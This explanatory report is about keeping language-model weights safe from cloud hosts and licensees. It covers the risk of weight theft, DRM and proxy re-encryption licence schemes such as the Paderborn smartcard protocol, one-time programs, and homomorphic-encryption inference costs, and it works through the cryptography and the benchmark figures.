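# Preventing a Cloud Host from Copying Model Weights: Licences, Encrypted Execution and Anonymous Metering

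## What the model owner, the host and the user each need protected

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer produces the weights through training, a long computation that adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's design, or architecture, can run the model without asking the developer.

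Developers often let other companies run their models. Cloud companies offer the models to their own customers, and some large customers want to run a model on their own premises. The machine running the model normally holds the weights in readable form, so the company operating it could keep a copy. Sellers of software, music and films faced much the same problem earlier. Cryptographers designed licence schemes for them, some of which also let paying customers stay anonymous. Whether such schemes can work for a language model depends on what each party wants to hide from the others and whom it has to trust.

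*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve more protection than the rest of the model. Training reportedly cost 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights hold the result of that spending. A thief who has them needs only the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A stolen copy also runs without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, so RAND treats theft as a possible national security matter as well as a commercial loss.

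### Three parties, and where the model runs

The model owner holds the rights to the weights, the host operates the machines that run the model, and the user buys access and sends requests. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes what each of them wants. The owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret without having to trust the host or the user. The user wants the same for requests and answers. The host wants to be able to assure both of them that it cannot see their secrets.

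A model owner may rent cloud machines and build the service itself, or it may hand the model to a cloud company that sells access to it. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, works the second way. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, each model provider has one deployment account per region, which an Amazon team owns and operates. AWS copies the provider's software into that account, which the provider cannot access. This keeps users' prompts hidden from the owner, but it also prevents the owner from checking what happens to its model.

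An owner that rents machines controls more of the software, but not the hardware. The paper *CloakLM* (2026) argues that cloud security work has focused on users' data and largely neglected model weights in the memory of accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do a model's arithmetic.

The alternative is to install the model on the customer's own machines. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes an arrangement in which the customer buys and maintains a server of a type Google has certified, and Google supplies and manages the software. Gemini runs inside virtual machines designed so that the customer cannot read their memory. Google checks them remotely through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. According to Google Cloud, the virtual machines shut down if the connection to Google fails for more than 30 minutes. TechTarget's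 *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises.

A customer with such a server is both host and user. Its data stays in the building, but the model owner has to send it the weights and worry about a host that would gain directly from unlimited free use. *MirageNet* (2026) covers the same arrangement on a smaller scale, where developers put models on users' own devices to avoid the delay of sending data to the cloud and back.

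### Why the host ends up with readable weights

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the machine passes a list of numbers through many layers, and in each layer it multiplies the list by a table of weights. If the inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, one output of a layer is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A machine has to decrypt weights protected by ordinary encryption before it can calculate with them. With a weight of 0.5 and an input of 4, the product is 2, but encryption turns the 0.5 into bits that look random, and multiplying those by 4 gives nothing useful. Noor, Rafee and colleagues point out in *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) that every new token requires loading the entire set of weights again. The weights therefore stay readable in working memory for as long as the service runs. Homomorphic encryption does allow computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic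 judged in 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for models of this size.

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble a file and to restore it. Cryptographers call the readable version plaintext and the scrambled version ciphertext. The method is fast, so it is the natural choice for large files. AES, the usual standard, uses a key of at most 32 bytes. The seller still has to get that key to the right person and nobody else.

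Public-key encryption handles that step with a pair of keys. The recipient publishes one key, anyone can encrypt with it, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt the result. A seller can therefore encrypt a large file once with a symmetric content key, then encrypt that key separately for each buyer. If the recipient changes, proxy re-encryption can convert a ciphertext for one key into a ciphertext for another without decrypting it. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The holder of the private key computes a short value from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

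Digital rights management, or DRM, combines these tools so that a seller can hand over a film or a program and still control its use. The seller distributes the file in encrypted form and sells a licence, a signed statement of what the buyer may do. Trusted software or hardware checks the licence before it lets the content key decrypt the file. DRM is much harder than ordinary encryption because it must guard against misuse by the recipient as well as access by outsiders.

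Ordinary encryption, in storage and in transit, defeats someone who steals a disk or taps a network cable, but not the party that must decrypt the file to use it. According to AWS's *Encryption of custom models* page, a customer can have its model stored under a key it manages, but AWS then creates a standing permission that lets Bedrock decrypt with that key. Bedrock could not run the model without this permission. RAND places disk and network encryption at the second of its five security levels and asks for protection of weights in use only at the fourth, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state-sponsored hackers. In mid-2024 RAND considered the hardware for this protection unready for production. Google now supplies Gemini in protected virtual machines for servers that customers buy, which suggests that this has changed.

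An exposure of less than a minute can be long enough to copy a whole model. A model of 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, fills 70 gigabytes, or 560 gigabits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in 56 seconds. The Google-certified server has four network ports of 100 gigabits per second each, which together could transfer it in 1.4 seconds if memory and disks kept up.

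Anyone who can read the weights even briefly can therefore copy them, and the copy still works after the owner ends the contract or withdraws the key. Google's 30-minute rule stops a disconnected customer from running the model, but it doesn't prevent copying either. A customer who could read the weights would need only a minute to copy them, so the protection against copying has to come from the sealed memory.

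RAND considers large models somewhat safer because frontier models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Its fourth security level includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave, but the experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about whether such limits work. To make copying the 70-gigabyte model take a year, all outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 18 kilobits per second. That is roughly 550 tokens of text per second, which a busy service can exceed with its answers alone. A more basic problem is that a host running someone else's model sets the limits on its own network. The traffic would not look unusual either, since Noor and colleagues describe moving many gigabytes of weights across networks as a routine step when a cloud service restarts after scaling down to zero.

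### Honest-but-curious and malicious hosts

Security researchers state how badly they expect each party to behave. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn whatever it can from what it sees, while a malicious party departs from the protocol when that helps it. Petrlic and Sekula (2013), in *Unlinkable content playbacks in a multiparty DRM system (full version)*, designed a licence scheme with three kinds of party similar to the ones here: a content provider that sells licences, distributors that stream the content, and users. They assumed that the provider and distributors were honest-but-curious, and that users would actively try to play content without a licence.

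*SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private use of language models, still assumes that the GPU performs every computation as specified while the service provider can watch. In that design the provider owns both the model and the server, so the weights never leave its control and are easy to keep from users. If an outside company runs the server, the owner has to place the weights on that company's machines and loses this protection.

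An honest-but-curious host follows the protocol but records what passes through its memory, including any weights that appear there in plaintext. A scheme proved secure against such a host therefore protects the weights only if the host never sees them unencrypted. Many of these proofs concern other properties, such as whether the host can track users. A malicious host can also alter the software, falsify its logs or misreport how often it ran the model.

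Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that an owner's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published safety and security commitments, required its security standard for certain models to withstand corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and Habryka reasoned that if an executive at one of them ordered it, staff with physical access to the machines could extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of this at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think it worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

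Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Another reply from Anthropic's side called the scenario out of scope and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. It was based on a May 2025 amendment to the policy that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Habryka objected that hardly anyone would count another company's executives as insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced the version in dispute; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The disagreement was about motive and the wording of a promise, and neither reply described a mechanism that would prevent a determined host from reading the weights. The 6 per cent figure was a guess, and reasonable estimates could differ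 by a factor of ten.

### Four different failures

The worst outcome for the owner is that the host or one of its employees copies the weights. In January 2024, files called "miqu-1-70b" appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The customer had the weights with Mistral's consent. The files were still online when the article appeared, and no licence can control how a leaked copy is used.

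A host can also cheat the owner without copying the weights. For example, it could run the model for 1,000 paid requests, report only 600 and keep the owner's share of the revenue from the other 400. Hiding the weights from the host does not prevent this, because the host can still run the sealed program without reporting every request. The owner also needs a count of requests that the host cannot falsify.

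The user may cheat by using more than the licence allows. Petrlic and Sekula list the usual licence models. One permits at most n runs, and pay-per-run is the case where each payment buys a single run. Another permits unlimited runs until a certain date. Enforcing the limit on runs requires a counter that the user cannot reset, and enforcing the date requires a clock that the user cannot turn back. Counting runs is simple for films, because one viewing is much like another, but requests to a language model vary enormously in length. A prepaid balance of 100 dollars therefore works best as an at-most-n licence with n counted in tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, it would buy 20 million. A user who manages to spend the balance twice costs the owner 100 dollars but does not expose the weights.

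The user also needs protection from anyone assembling a record of what they ask and when. Petrlic and Sekula take their privacy terms from Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010). A user is anonymous if an observer cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of possible users, called the anonymity set. Two requests are unlinkable if watching the system gives the observer essentially no help in telling whether they come from the same person.

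A user can be anonymous while their requests are still linkable. Suppose 1,000 equally active users share a service. Before the host looks at any data, the chance that two given requests come from the same user is 1 in 1,000. If both carry the same account number, the chance rises to 1, even though the host may not know whose account it is. Petrlic and Sekula consider this kind of anonymity insufficient, because outside information can later connect a pseudonymous profile to a name, as happened with a supposedly anonymous database of Netflix customers.

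In the cloud arrangement, the host is better placed than the owner to build such a profile. AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting under which AWS may keep requests and answers for human review. Some model owners require this setting as a condition of access, although they never see the content themselves. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS keeps all traffic for certain models for up to 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

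The owner has its own reason to want requests linked, because a user could reconstruct the model from a large number of its answers. *SpliTEE* leaves such attacks out of scope, and RAND recommends slowing them by capping the number of requests under one set of credentials. A cap works only if the system can tell which requests belong together, which unlinkability is meant to prevent.

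## Licence schemes from cloud software and the moment the host gets the plaintext

From 2012 to 2014, Ronald Petrlic, Christoph Sorge and Stephan Sekula at the University of Paderborn looked for a way to limit each customer's use without linking the customer's requests. In the market they imagined, people buy programs from software providers and run them at other companies' computing centres. Every run would need a valid licence, but neither the provider nor the computing centre could compile a record of what a customer had run. A hosted language model fits this description if the weights take the place of the program.

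Most of the group's papers are behind paywalls, with only the abstracts free to read. The main exception is Petrlic and Sekula's 2013 paper, which also describes the earlier schemes, so that description and the abstracts are the public record of how the work developed.

### From re-encrypting programs to re-encrypting keys

Petrlic and Sorge (2012), in *Privacy-Preserving DRM for Cloud Computing*, tied each licence to its buyer and required a check before every run. A computing centre might still link the runs of a customer who brought the same encrypted file every time, so they re-encrypted the software. To do this, they combined homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing separately. Using homomorphic encryption to re-encrypt a program is far easier than using it to run the program in encrypted form. But Petrlic and Sekula later described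 the method as rather complex, with a huge communication overhead.

Petrlic (2012), in *Proxy Re-Encryption in a Privacy-Preserving Cloud Computing DRM Scheme*, switched to proxy re-encryption, but the new scheme still re-encrypted the entire program for each run and needed a service provider that all sides had to trust. Petrlic, Sekula and Sorge (2013) developed the architecture further in the journal article *A privacy-friendly Architecture for future Cloud Computing*. According to the publisher's summary, *Locking down the cloud* (2013), the user authorises a service provider to buy a program, and the software provider sends the service provider an encrypted copy with the licence. The service provider stores the program without learning which one it is. The user then starts each run anonymously at a computing centre of their choice.

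In the group's other designs, the program or film still ran at an outside centre. In *Privacy-Preserving Digital Rights Management in a Trusted Cloud Environment* (2012), Petrlic put the keys into a software key store that moves around the cloud with the program. Joshi and Petrlic (2013), in *Towards practical privacy-preserving Digital Rights Management for Cloud Computing*, reduced the computation and communication but kept a trusted third party to check licences. Petrlic and Sorge (2014), in *Privacy-Preserving Digital Rights Management based on Attribute-based Encryption*, built the licence check into the encryption. In attribute-based encryption, a ciphertext carries a policy, and only a key that satisfies the policy can open it.

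Petrlic and Sekula's 2013 protocol does without the trusted third party. On each run, it re-encrypts only the short content key for the host that will do the work. Petrlic and Sekula use "content" to mean software as well as films and music.

### How proxy re-encryption works

In the proxy re-encryption that Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss proposed in 1998, a go-between called the proxy converts messages encrypted for Alice into messages for Bob. Their scheme relies on a kind of arithmetic in which it is easy to raise a number g to a secret power and practically impossible to work back from the result to the power. Alice has a secret number a and publishes g^a. To send her a message m, the sender picks a random number k and transmits

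(m·g^k, g^(a·k))

Alice raises the second part to the power 1/a to get g^k, then divides the first part by g^k. If the proxy holds b/a, where b is Bob's secret, it can raise the second part to that power to get g^(b·k). Bob can then open the message with b.

The scheme has two serious weaknesses. The proxy can invert b/a and convert Bob's messages for Alice, whether or not Bob agreed. If Bob and the proxy work together, they can multiply a/b by b and obtain Alice's secret. Ivan and Dodis made the conversion one-way in 2003 by splitting Alice's secret between the proxy and Bob, but the proxy and Bob could still recover it by adding their shares.

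Petrlic and Sekula chose a later scheme, which Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2005) published in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*. It uses a bilinear map, a function e that takes two numbers from one group, combines them and multiplies their exponents:

e(g^x, g^y) = Z^(x·y), where Z = e(g, g)

The result lies in a different group, and calculations with exponents wrap around at a large prime number q. Alice now has two secrets, a1 for messages she passes on and a2 for messages she accepts from others. She publishes Z^a1 and g^a2, and Bob does the same with b1 and b2. To encrypt m so that Alice can pass it on, the sender picks a random k and transmits

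(g^k, m·Z^(a1·k))

Alice makes the re-encryption key by raising Bob's public value g^b2 to the power a1, which gives g^(a1·b2). She does not need Bob's help for this. The proxy applies the map to g^k and the re-encryption key and leaves the second part of the message alone:

(Z^(a1·b2·k), m·Z^(a1·k))

If Bob calls the two parts α and β, he can recover the message as

m = β / α^(1/b2)

This works because raising α to the power 1/b2 removes b2 from the exponent and leaves Z^(a1·k), the factor that hides m in β. For example, let q = 11, a1 = 3, b2 = 4 and k = 5. The exponent of α is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11. Dividing by 4 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 4 × 3 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. So the exponent of α^(1/b2) is 5 × 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The exponent in β is also 3 × 5 = 15, so the two factors cancel.

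The proxy has g^k and g^(a1·b2), but without b2 it cannot compute Z^(a1·k) from them. Ateniese and colleagues proved the scheme secure even if the proxy publishes everything it holds, assuming that a certain problem about bilinear maps is hard. Bob and the proxy can no longer find Alice's secret a1 by working together. They can still raise the re-encryption key to the power 1/b2 to get g^a1, which decrypts every message that Alice could have passed on, and they can give that value to anyone. In the 2006 journal version, Ateniese and colleagues argued that this was not so damaging, since Alice already trusts Bob enough to let him decrypt.

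### The 2013 protocol step by step

Petrlic and Sekula gave Alice's role to a smartcard, a small tamper-resistant chip such as the SIM card in a phone. The host takes Bob's role, and the user's phone is the proxy. They expected users to try to get around the licence, so the secrets and the counter stay on the card, and the phone handles only values that are safe to reveal.

Buying a licence works like this:

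1. The user enters a PIN, and the card generates new secrets a1 and a2 for this purchase alone.
2. The provider sends a random number. The card signs it together with the new public key, which proves that a genuine card holds the secrets. The phone forwards the signature along with an anonymous payment.
3. The provider writes and signs a licence containing an identification number, the time, the title and the terms, for example "at most 10 runs". It encrypts the licence and the content key for the card's new public key.
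4. The phone stores the encrypted content key. The card checks the licence and stores it.

To run the content, the user picks any host:

5. The host generates a key pair for this one request. It sends the phone a signed certificate with the new public key, an identification number and the time.
6. The card checks that the certificate comes from a recognised host, that its number is new and that its time is later than the last time the card recorded.
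7. The card compares its counter with the licence. If any runs remain, it adds one to the counter and computes the re-encryption key g^(a1·b2), where b2 is the host's one-time secret.
8. The phone converts the encrypted content key with the re-encryption key and sends the result to the host.
9. The host recovers the content key, decrypts the content that it has fetched from the provider, and runs or streams it.

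If a licence allows ten runs, the eleventh attempt stops at step 7. The user might try to reuse an old re-encryption key, since the phone has had access to it. Petrlic and Sekula prevent this by having the host retire its key pair after each request and reject anything encrypted under an old one, so part of the enforcement depends on the host. Ateniese and colleagues had proposed re-encryption keys that expire, but their version needs a trusted server to broadcast a random number for each period, and Petrlic and Sekula wanted to avoid trusted servers.

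Licences that run until a date are weaker, because the card has no clock. It learns the time only from the licences and host certificates it accepts. A host colluding with a customer could let them keep using an expired licence by stamping each certificate one second after the last. A hostile host could stamp a certificate with the year 2099, after which the card would reject every correctly dated certificate and every new licence as out of date. Petrlic and Sekula assumed that hosts follow the protocol, so their design handles neither case.

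### What the group built and measured

Petrlic and Sekula wrote a demonstration app for a Samsung Galaxy Nexus, a smartphone of the time, and measured step 8. Converting 128 bytes took 302 milliseconds. They describe 128 bytes as the length of a symmetric key, but the longest AES key is 32 bytes. The figure probably refers to the number that carries the key in the encrypted message, which has to be much longer than the key.

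They did not implement step 7, in which the card computes the re-encryption key, because they had no suitable smartcard. The standard programming interface for such cards returned only a scrambled form of the result. Their own version of the arithmetic was too slow because it could not use the card's fast cryptographic circuits, which were proprietary. They cited another team that had done similar arithmetic on a card, and a commercial card whose specifications suggested that it could perform this step. The protocol was plausible on 2013 hardware, but nobody had run it from end to end.

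For a large model, the main saving comes from having the phone convert only a key. At 302 milliseconds per 128 bytes, the phone would take 5.2 years to convert all 70 gigabytes of the model from the earlier example. A data centre would be far faster, but it would have to repeat the work for every run. Ateniese and colleagues measured the same effect in an encrypted file system. When each block had its own key, reading a 40-megabyte file took 5,124 re-encryptions, which was too slow to be practical. With one key for the whole file, it took two, and they could not detect any slowdown.

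The file format in *CryptoTensors* (2025) falls between these extremes. It encrypts each tensor (a table of weights) under a separate key, and anyone with the keys can decrypt the model in ordinary Python software. A model with 500 tensors would need 500 conversions, or about two and a half minutes on the 2013 phone, unless the owner encrypted all the tensor keys under a single master key.

### How the buyer stays anonymous

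The provider must verify that a card is genuine without learning which card it is. Petrlic and Sekula solved this by giving every card the same private key and certificate. The secrets a1 and a2 are new for each purchase, so the provider cannot use them to link purchases. The payment method reveals buyers' identities only if they cheat. Users connect through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from by passing it through several relays.

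The host receives a content key that the phone has re-encrypted for a one-time public key, so the encrypted key is different on every run. The decrypted key is always the same, because the provider uses one content key per title for all buyers. Privacy requires this shared key, because if each buyer had their own, the host would recognise a returning buyer as soon as it decrypted the key.

The card can also enforce rules about who may buy. The issuer can store the owner's date of birth or home country on it, and the card then blocks purchases the owner is not entitled to make, without revealing anything about the owner to the provider.

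Sharing one private key among all cards is a serious risk for the content owner. If somebody extracted the key from a single card and published it, anyone could sign a purchase with secrets generated on a laptop, pay for one run and receive the content key in a form the laptop can decrypt. Since the provider distributes the encrypted content openly, the buyer would have a complete readable copy. The provider could stop this only by withdrawing the certificate, which would disable every honest card as well. For a film, the result is one more pirated title, but a developer that protected its weights this way would be relying on the physical security of the weakest card in circulation.

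### What the host has after the first run

Breaking a card takes skill, but a host receives the content key during normal operation. After step 9 it has the key and the readable content, and it can keep both without violating the protocol because no step requires it to erase either.

Suppose a customer buys a licence for one run of the 70-gigabyte model. The card allows the run, sets its counter to one and refuses a second run. The counter limits only the customer, because the host now has the content key and 70 gigabytes of readable weights and can answer requests from anyone, at any time, without a card.

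Petrlic and Sekula describe this danger, but only in connection with users. The card must check that a certificate belongs to a host, because otherwise a user could submit their own public key, obtain a matching re-encryption key, decrypt the content key and gain unlimited access to the content. The scheme gives a genuine host this same access by design.

This was a reasonable choice for films and music. Streaming companies sign contracts with studios and depend on them for future titles, and Petrlic and Sekula were concerned that such companies would track their customers. They required the protocol to protect content from outsiders who have not bought a licence and to enforce licences against users. The protocol works under their assumption that hosts are honest but curious and would not sell the content themselves. It does not stop a malicious host from copying an owner's model.

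Anonymity makes matters worse for the owner, because a host can buy a licence as an anonymous customer and run the content on its own machines. It then has the weights for the price of one run, and the owner cannot tell that the buyer was a host. The card accepts any host with a certificate from a recognised authority, and Petrlic and Sekula count this free choice of host among the advantages of their scheme. For model weights, the choice increases the risk of a leak. If 20 hosts held certificates and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33 per cent.

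In 2005, Ateniese and colleagues considered a hospital that gives a pharmacy the right to decrypt patient files and might want a guarantee that the information goes no further. They hoped for a scheme in which the pharmacy could hand over its decryption ability only by giving away its own secret key. No known scheme had this property, and they called achieving it the main open problem in the field. They also noted that the pharmacy could always decrypt the files and forward the plaintext, so even such a scheme would not protect the hospital against a dishonest pharmacy. A model owner faces the same problem with a host that can decrypt the weights.

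Changing the content key every week, or giving each host a different one, doesn't prevent copying either, because the host can use a decrypted copy without a key. *CloakLM* notes that the weights of a model in service stay unchanged across millions of requests. A copy made on the first day is therefore as good as the original until the owner releases a new model. Separate keys for each tensor don't help, because the host needs all of them to produce a single token.

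*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) addresses cases where an owner licenses a model out or installs it on a customer's machines, so that a working copy can leave the protected environment. It proposes locking the model by altering selected weights and storing their positions and original values as a key. Someone who steals only the locked file gets a model of little use. However, an authorised host needs the original values to run the model properly, so the owner would also have to prevent the host from accessing them.

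### What licences can still do

A licence check helps against a host that under-reports paid requests. Under the Paderborn protocol, the owner sells the licences directly and is paid before the run begins, so the owner does not depend on the host's report. The host can still cheat by serving customers who have no licence, but it has to find those customers and collect their money itself.

The protocol would also work differently for a language model than for a film. Decrypting 70 gigabytes for each question and then erasing them would be far too slow, so in practice the host would keep the weights loaded. It would already have the content key that arrives with each request, and could compare the two copies to confirm that the customer holds a valid licence. The encryption would then serve only to check licences, and would not protect the weights from the host.

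Licences on today's cloud platforms also restrict the customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists licensing among the ways to control how people use AI models, and describes how Amazon's and Google's platforms grant access to identified organisations, projects or individual access keys. The platforms can set tiers, make customers accept special terms for the most advanced models and withdraw access later. Unlike the Paderborn designs, these arrangements require the platform to know who the customer is. In both, the company running the model enforces the limits on others, and nothing in the scheme restricts what that company does with the weights.

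Developers who give weights to licensees know that a licensee may break the licence. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) assumes that someone who accepts a personal-use agreement may still sell a service based on the model or pass the weights to others. It proposes hiding a different watermark in each licensee's copy so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to its source. The watermark can help after a leak, but it does not stop a licensee from copying the weights.

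### Moving the licence check to a server

Lee, Wang and Rhee (2013), in *A Cloud-Based User-Friendly DRM System*, objected to smartcards because users had to carry a card reader with their mobile devices. In their system, a service provider between the user and the computing centre checks the licence.

The user buys a program through the service provider, which stores it in encrypted form with its licence. To start a run, the user sends the service provider a signed command, a partial re-encryption key for the chosen computing centre and a condition key. The condition key works only if it matches the condition the content provider set when encrypting the program, in this case the permitted number of runs. The service provider checks the signature and the licence, reduces the remaining runs by one, re-encrypts the program and sends it to the computing centre. The centre decrypts the program,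 runs it and returns the result.

Only the service provider can change the licence record, so the user has no card to break or counter to reset. An owner who trusts the service provider also gets a count of runs that does not come from the computing centre. However, the user loses privacy, because each user has a certificate and signs every command, which lets the service provider link all of that user's runs. Lee and colleagues left out anonymous payment to keep the system simple, and they assume that the parties do not cooperate to build a profile of the user.

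As in the Paderborn protocol, the computing centre still ends up with the decrypted program. After the first run, it can start the program again without asking the service provider, and those runs never appear in the count. Lee and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the service provider sees the program. In their overview, it decrypts the stored content before checking the licence, but in the detailed protocol it decrypts only the user's command. If the overview is right, the owner also has to trust the service provider not to copy the program.

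The design is also slow for large models, because the service provider re-encrypts and sends the whole program for every run. With the 70-gigabyte model and a 10-gigabit connection, a user would wait nearly a minute before the model began to answer. A computing centre could use this delay to justify keeping the weights between requests, and an owner who wanted a usable service would probably agree.

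### A limit that would bind the host

All these schemes count runs in one place and decrypt the program in another. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), in *One-Time Programs*, studied how to build the run limit into the program itself. They wanted a program that a person can run once, on any single input, without learning anything else about how it works. The idea extends to programs that run at most k times. They point out that software alone cannot enforce such a limit, since a person can always copy it and run it again.

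Their solution adds a simple memory device for each bit of the program's input, and each device holds two secret keys. When the user enters a 0 or a 1, the device releases the matching key and makes the other permanently unavailable. The program is scrambled and runs only with the released keys, so after the user has entered one complete input, it can't run on any other. Copying the scrambled program doesn't help, because the copy needs the same keys.

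A host with a program of this kind could run the model for one request and would then have nothing it could reuse. The hardware and computation required rule it out for language models. A prompt of 1,000 tokens at two bytes each is 16,000 bits, so one request would need at least 16,000 disposable devices. The owner would also have to prepare a new scrambled program for every request, covering the billions of multiplications behind each token of the answer.

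Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a shielded processor, an idea that goes back to proposals by Best in 1979 and Kent in 1980. The program stays encrypted outside the chip, which decrypts and runs each instruction internally. A counter inside the same chip would make the limit apply even to the machine's owner. In 2008 they thought such processors too complex and too expensive for the purpose. They also worried about side channels, such as timing or power use, that reveal what a chip is doing. The processor would use its secret key at every step of the computation, so a leak at any step could expose the whole program.

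## Computing on weights that stay encrypted

A host that could run a model without decrypting it would have nothing useful to copy. Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed running encrypted software this way in 1998, in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*. They wanted to protect small programs that travel between computers on their owner's behalf, for example to compare prices, and so run on machines the owner does not control. The common view at the time was that only tamper-proof hardware could protect them.

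In one protocol, the owner encrypts a function's coefficients and sends them to the host. For 2x² + 3x + 1, these are encrypted versions of 2, 3 and 1. The encryption scheme lets anyone add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one. A host with the input x = 4 multiplies the encrypted 2 by 16 and the encrypted 3 by 4, then adds both products to the encrypted 1 to get an encrypted 45. The host can copy the encrypted function and run it as often as it likes, but only the owner can read the results.

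A language model is harder because each layer works on the output of the one before. From the second layer on, the host would have to multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights, which Sander and Tschudin's method does not allow. Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted values in 2009. Researchers who apply such schemes to neural networks have mostly encrypted the user's data instead, leaving the model readable to the host. An early example, *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014), describes a hypothetical hospital that wants a cloud service to predict which patients will be readmitted without seeing their records.

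### Multiplying numbers the host cannot read

Most current systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, named after its designers' initials. Chen, Dai and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, describe a ciphertext in such schemes as a pair (c₀, c₁). The holder of the secret key s computes c₀ + c₁·s to get the message plus a small error.

A toy version leaves out the error and keeps only the last three digits of every result. Let s = 7. To encrypt 4, the user picks a random c₁ = 123 and sets c₀ = 4 − 123 × 7 = −857, which counts as 143. Decryption gives 143 + 123 × 7 = 1004, or 4. A host can multiply the hidden 4 by a weight of 2 without seeing the 4 or the answer, by doubling both parts to get (286, 246). The user decrypts this as 286 + 246 × 7 = 2008, or 8.

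Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers. Without the error, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could work out the key.

One CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers. The host can add two lists, multiply them position by position, or rotate a list, shifting every number along. To multiply a list by a table of weights, it splits the table into diagonals. If the table has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the encrypted list is (5, 6), the diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3). The host multiplies the first diagonal by (5, 6) to get (5, 24), and the second by the rotated list (6, 5) to get (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product.

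### Softmax, normalisation and refreshing

A language model needs more than additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, uses exponentials and division. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar scale, uses an inverse square root. CKKS can't compute these functions directly, so designers replace them with polynomials that approximate them over a chosen range of inputs.

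A wider input range requires a longer polynomial. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, measure the range on ordinary text and widen it by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that some inputs may still fall outside it. The polynomial can be badly wrong for those inputs, and the host cannot see when this happens.

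For softmax, they first shrink the scores so that a short polynomial is enough, then undo the shrinking in rounds. Each round squares every share and divides it by the sum of the squares, which gives the softmax of scores twice as large. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 when squared, then 0.69 and 0.31 after division. Most layers need two rounds, and the last layer needs five.

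Every multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity, which CKKS designers count in levels. In the settings Fan and colleagues use, a fresh ciphertext allows 37 multiplications in a row. The polynomials in the model's 32 layers have a total depth of 1,290, so the host has to refresh the ciphertexts repeatedly by bootstrapping, which restores the levels without decrypting. Bootstrapping is slow and adds some error of its own.

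### What encrypted prompts cost in 2026

Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted 128-token prompt using a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Their system, Themis, took 366.4 seconds. THOR, an earlier design for a much smaller model, took 1,651.9 seconds when they adapted it to the same task and hardware.

Much of the difference came from preparing the weights. The host has to convert readable weights into the form that CKKS arithmetic uses, and the THOR layout needed 425,984 separate pieces per layer. Themis arranges the weights so that each converted piece can be used with several ciphertexts, which cut the conversion time for the first layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

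Replacing the exact functions with polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. That test ran without encryption, and the paper has a placeholder where the figure for the encrypted run should be. The evidence for the encrypted version is a single prompt, on which it chose the expected next token in all three runs.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported faster times. Its software works out how to divide the calculation among several GPUs. A 128-token encrypted prompt took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Eight GPUs were less than four times as fast as one, partly because some refreshing steps have to wait for others to finish.

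Some designs save time by encrypting only part of the input. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs. According to Fan and colleagues, a 4,096-token input took 85 seconds, but only the last 128 tokens were encrypted.

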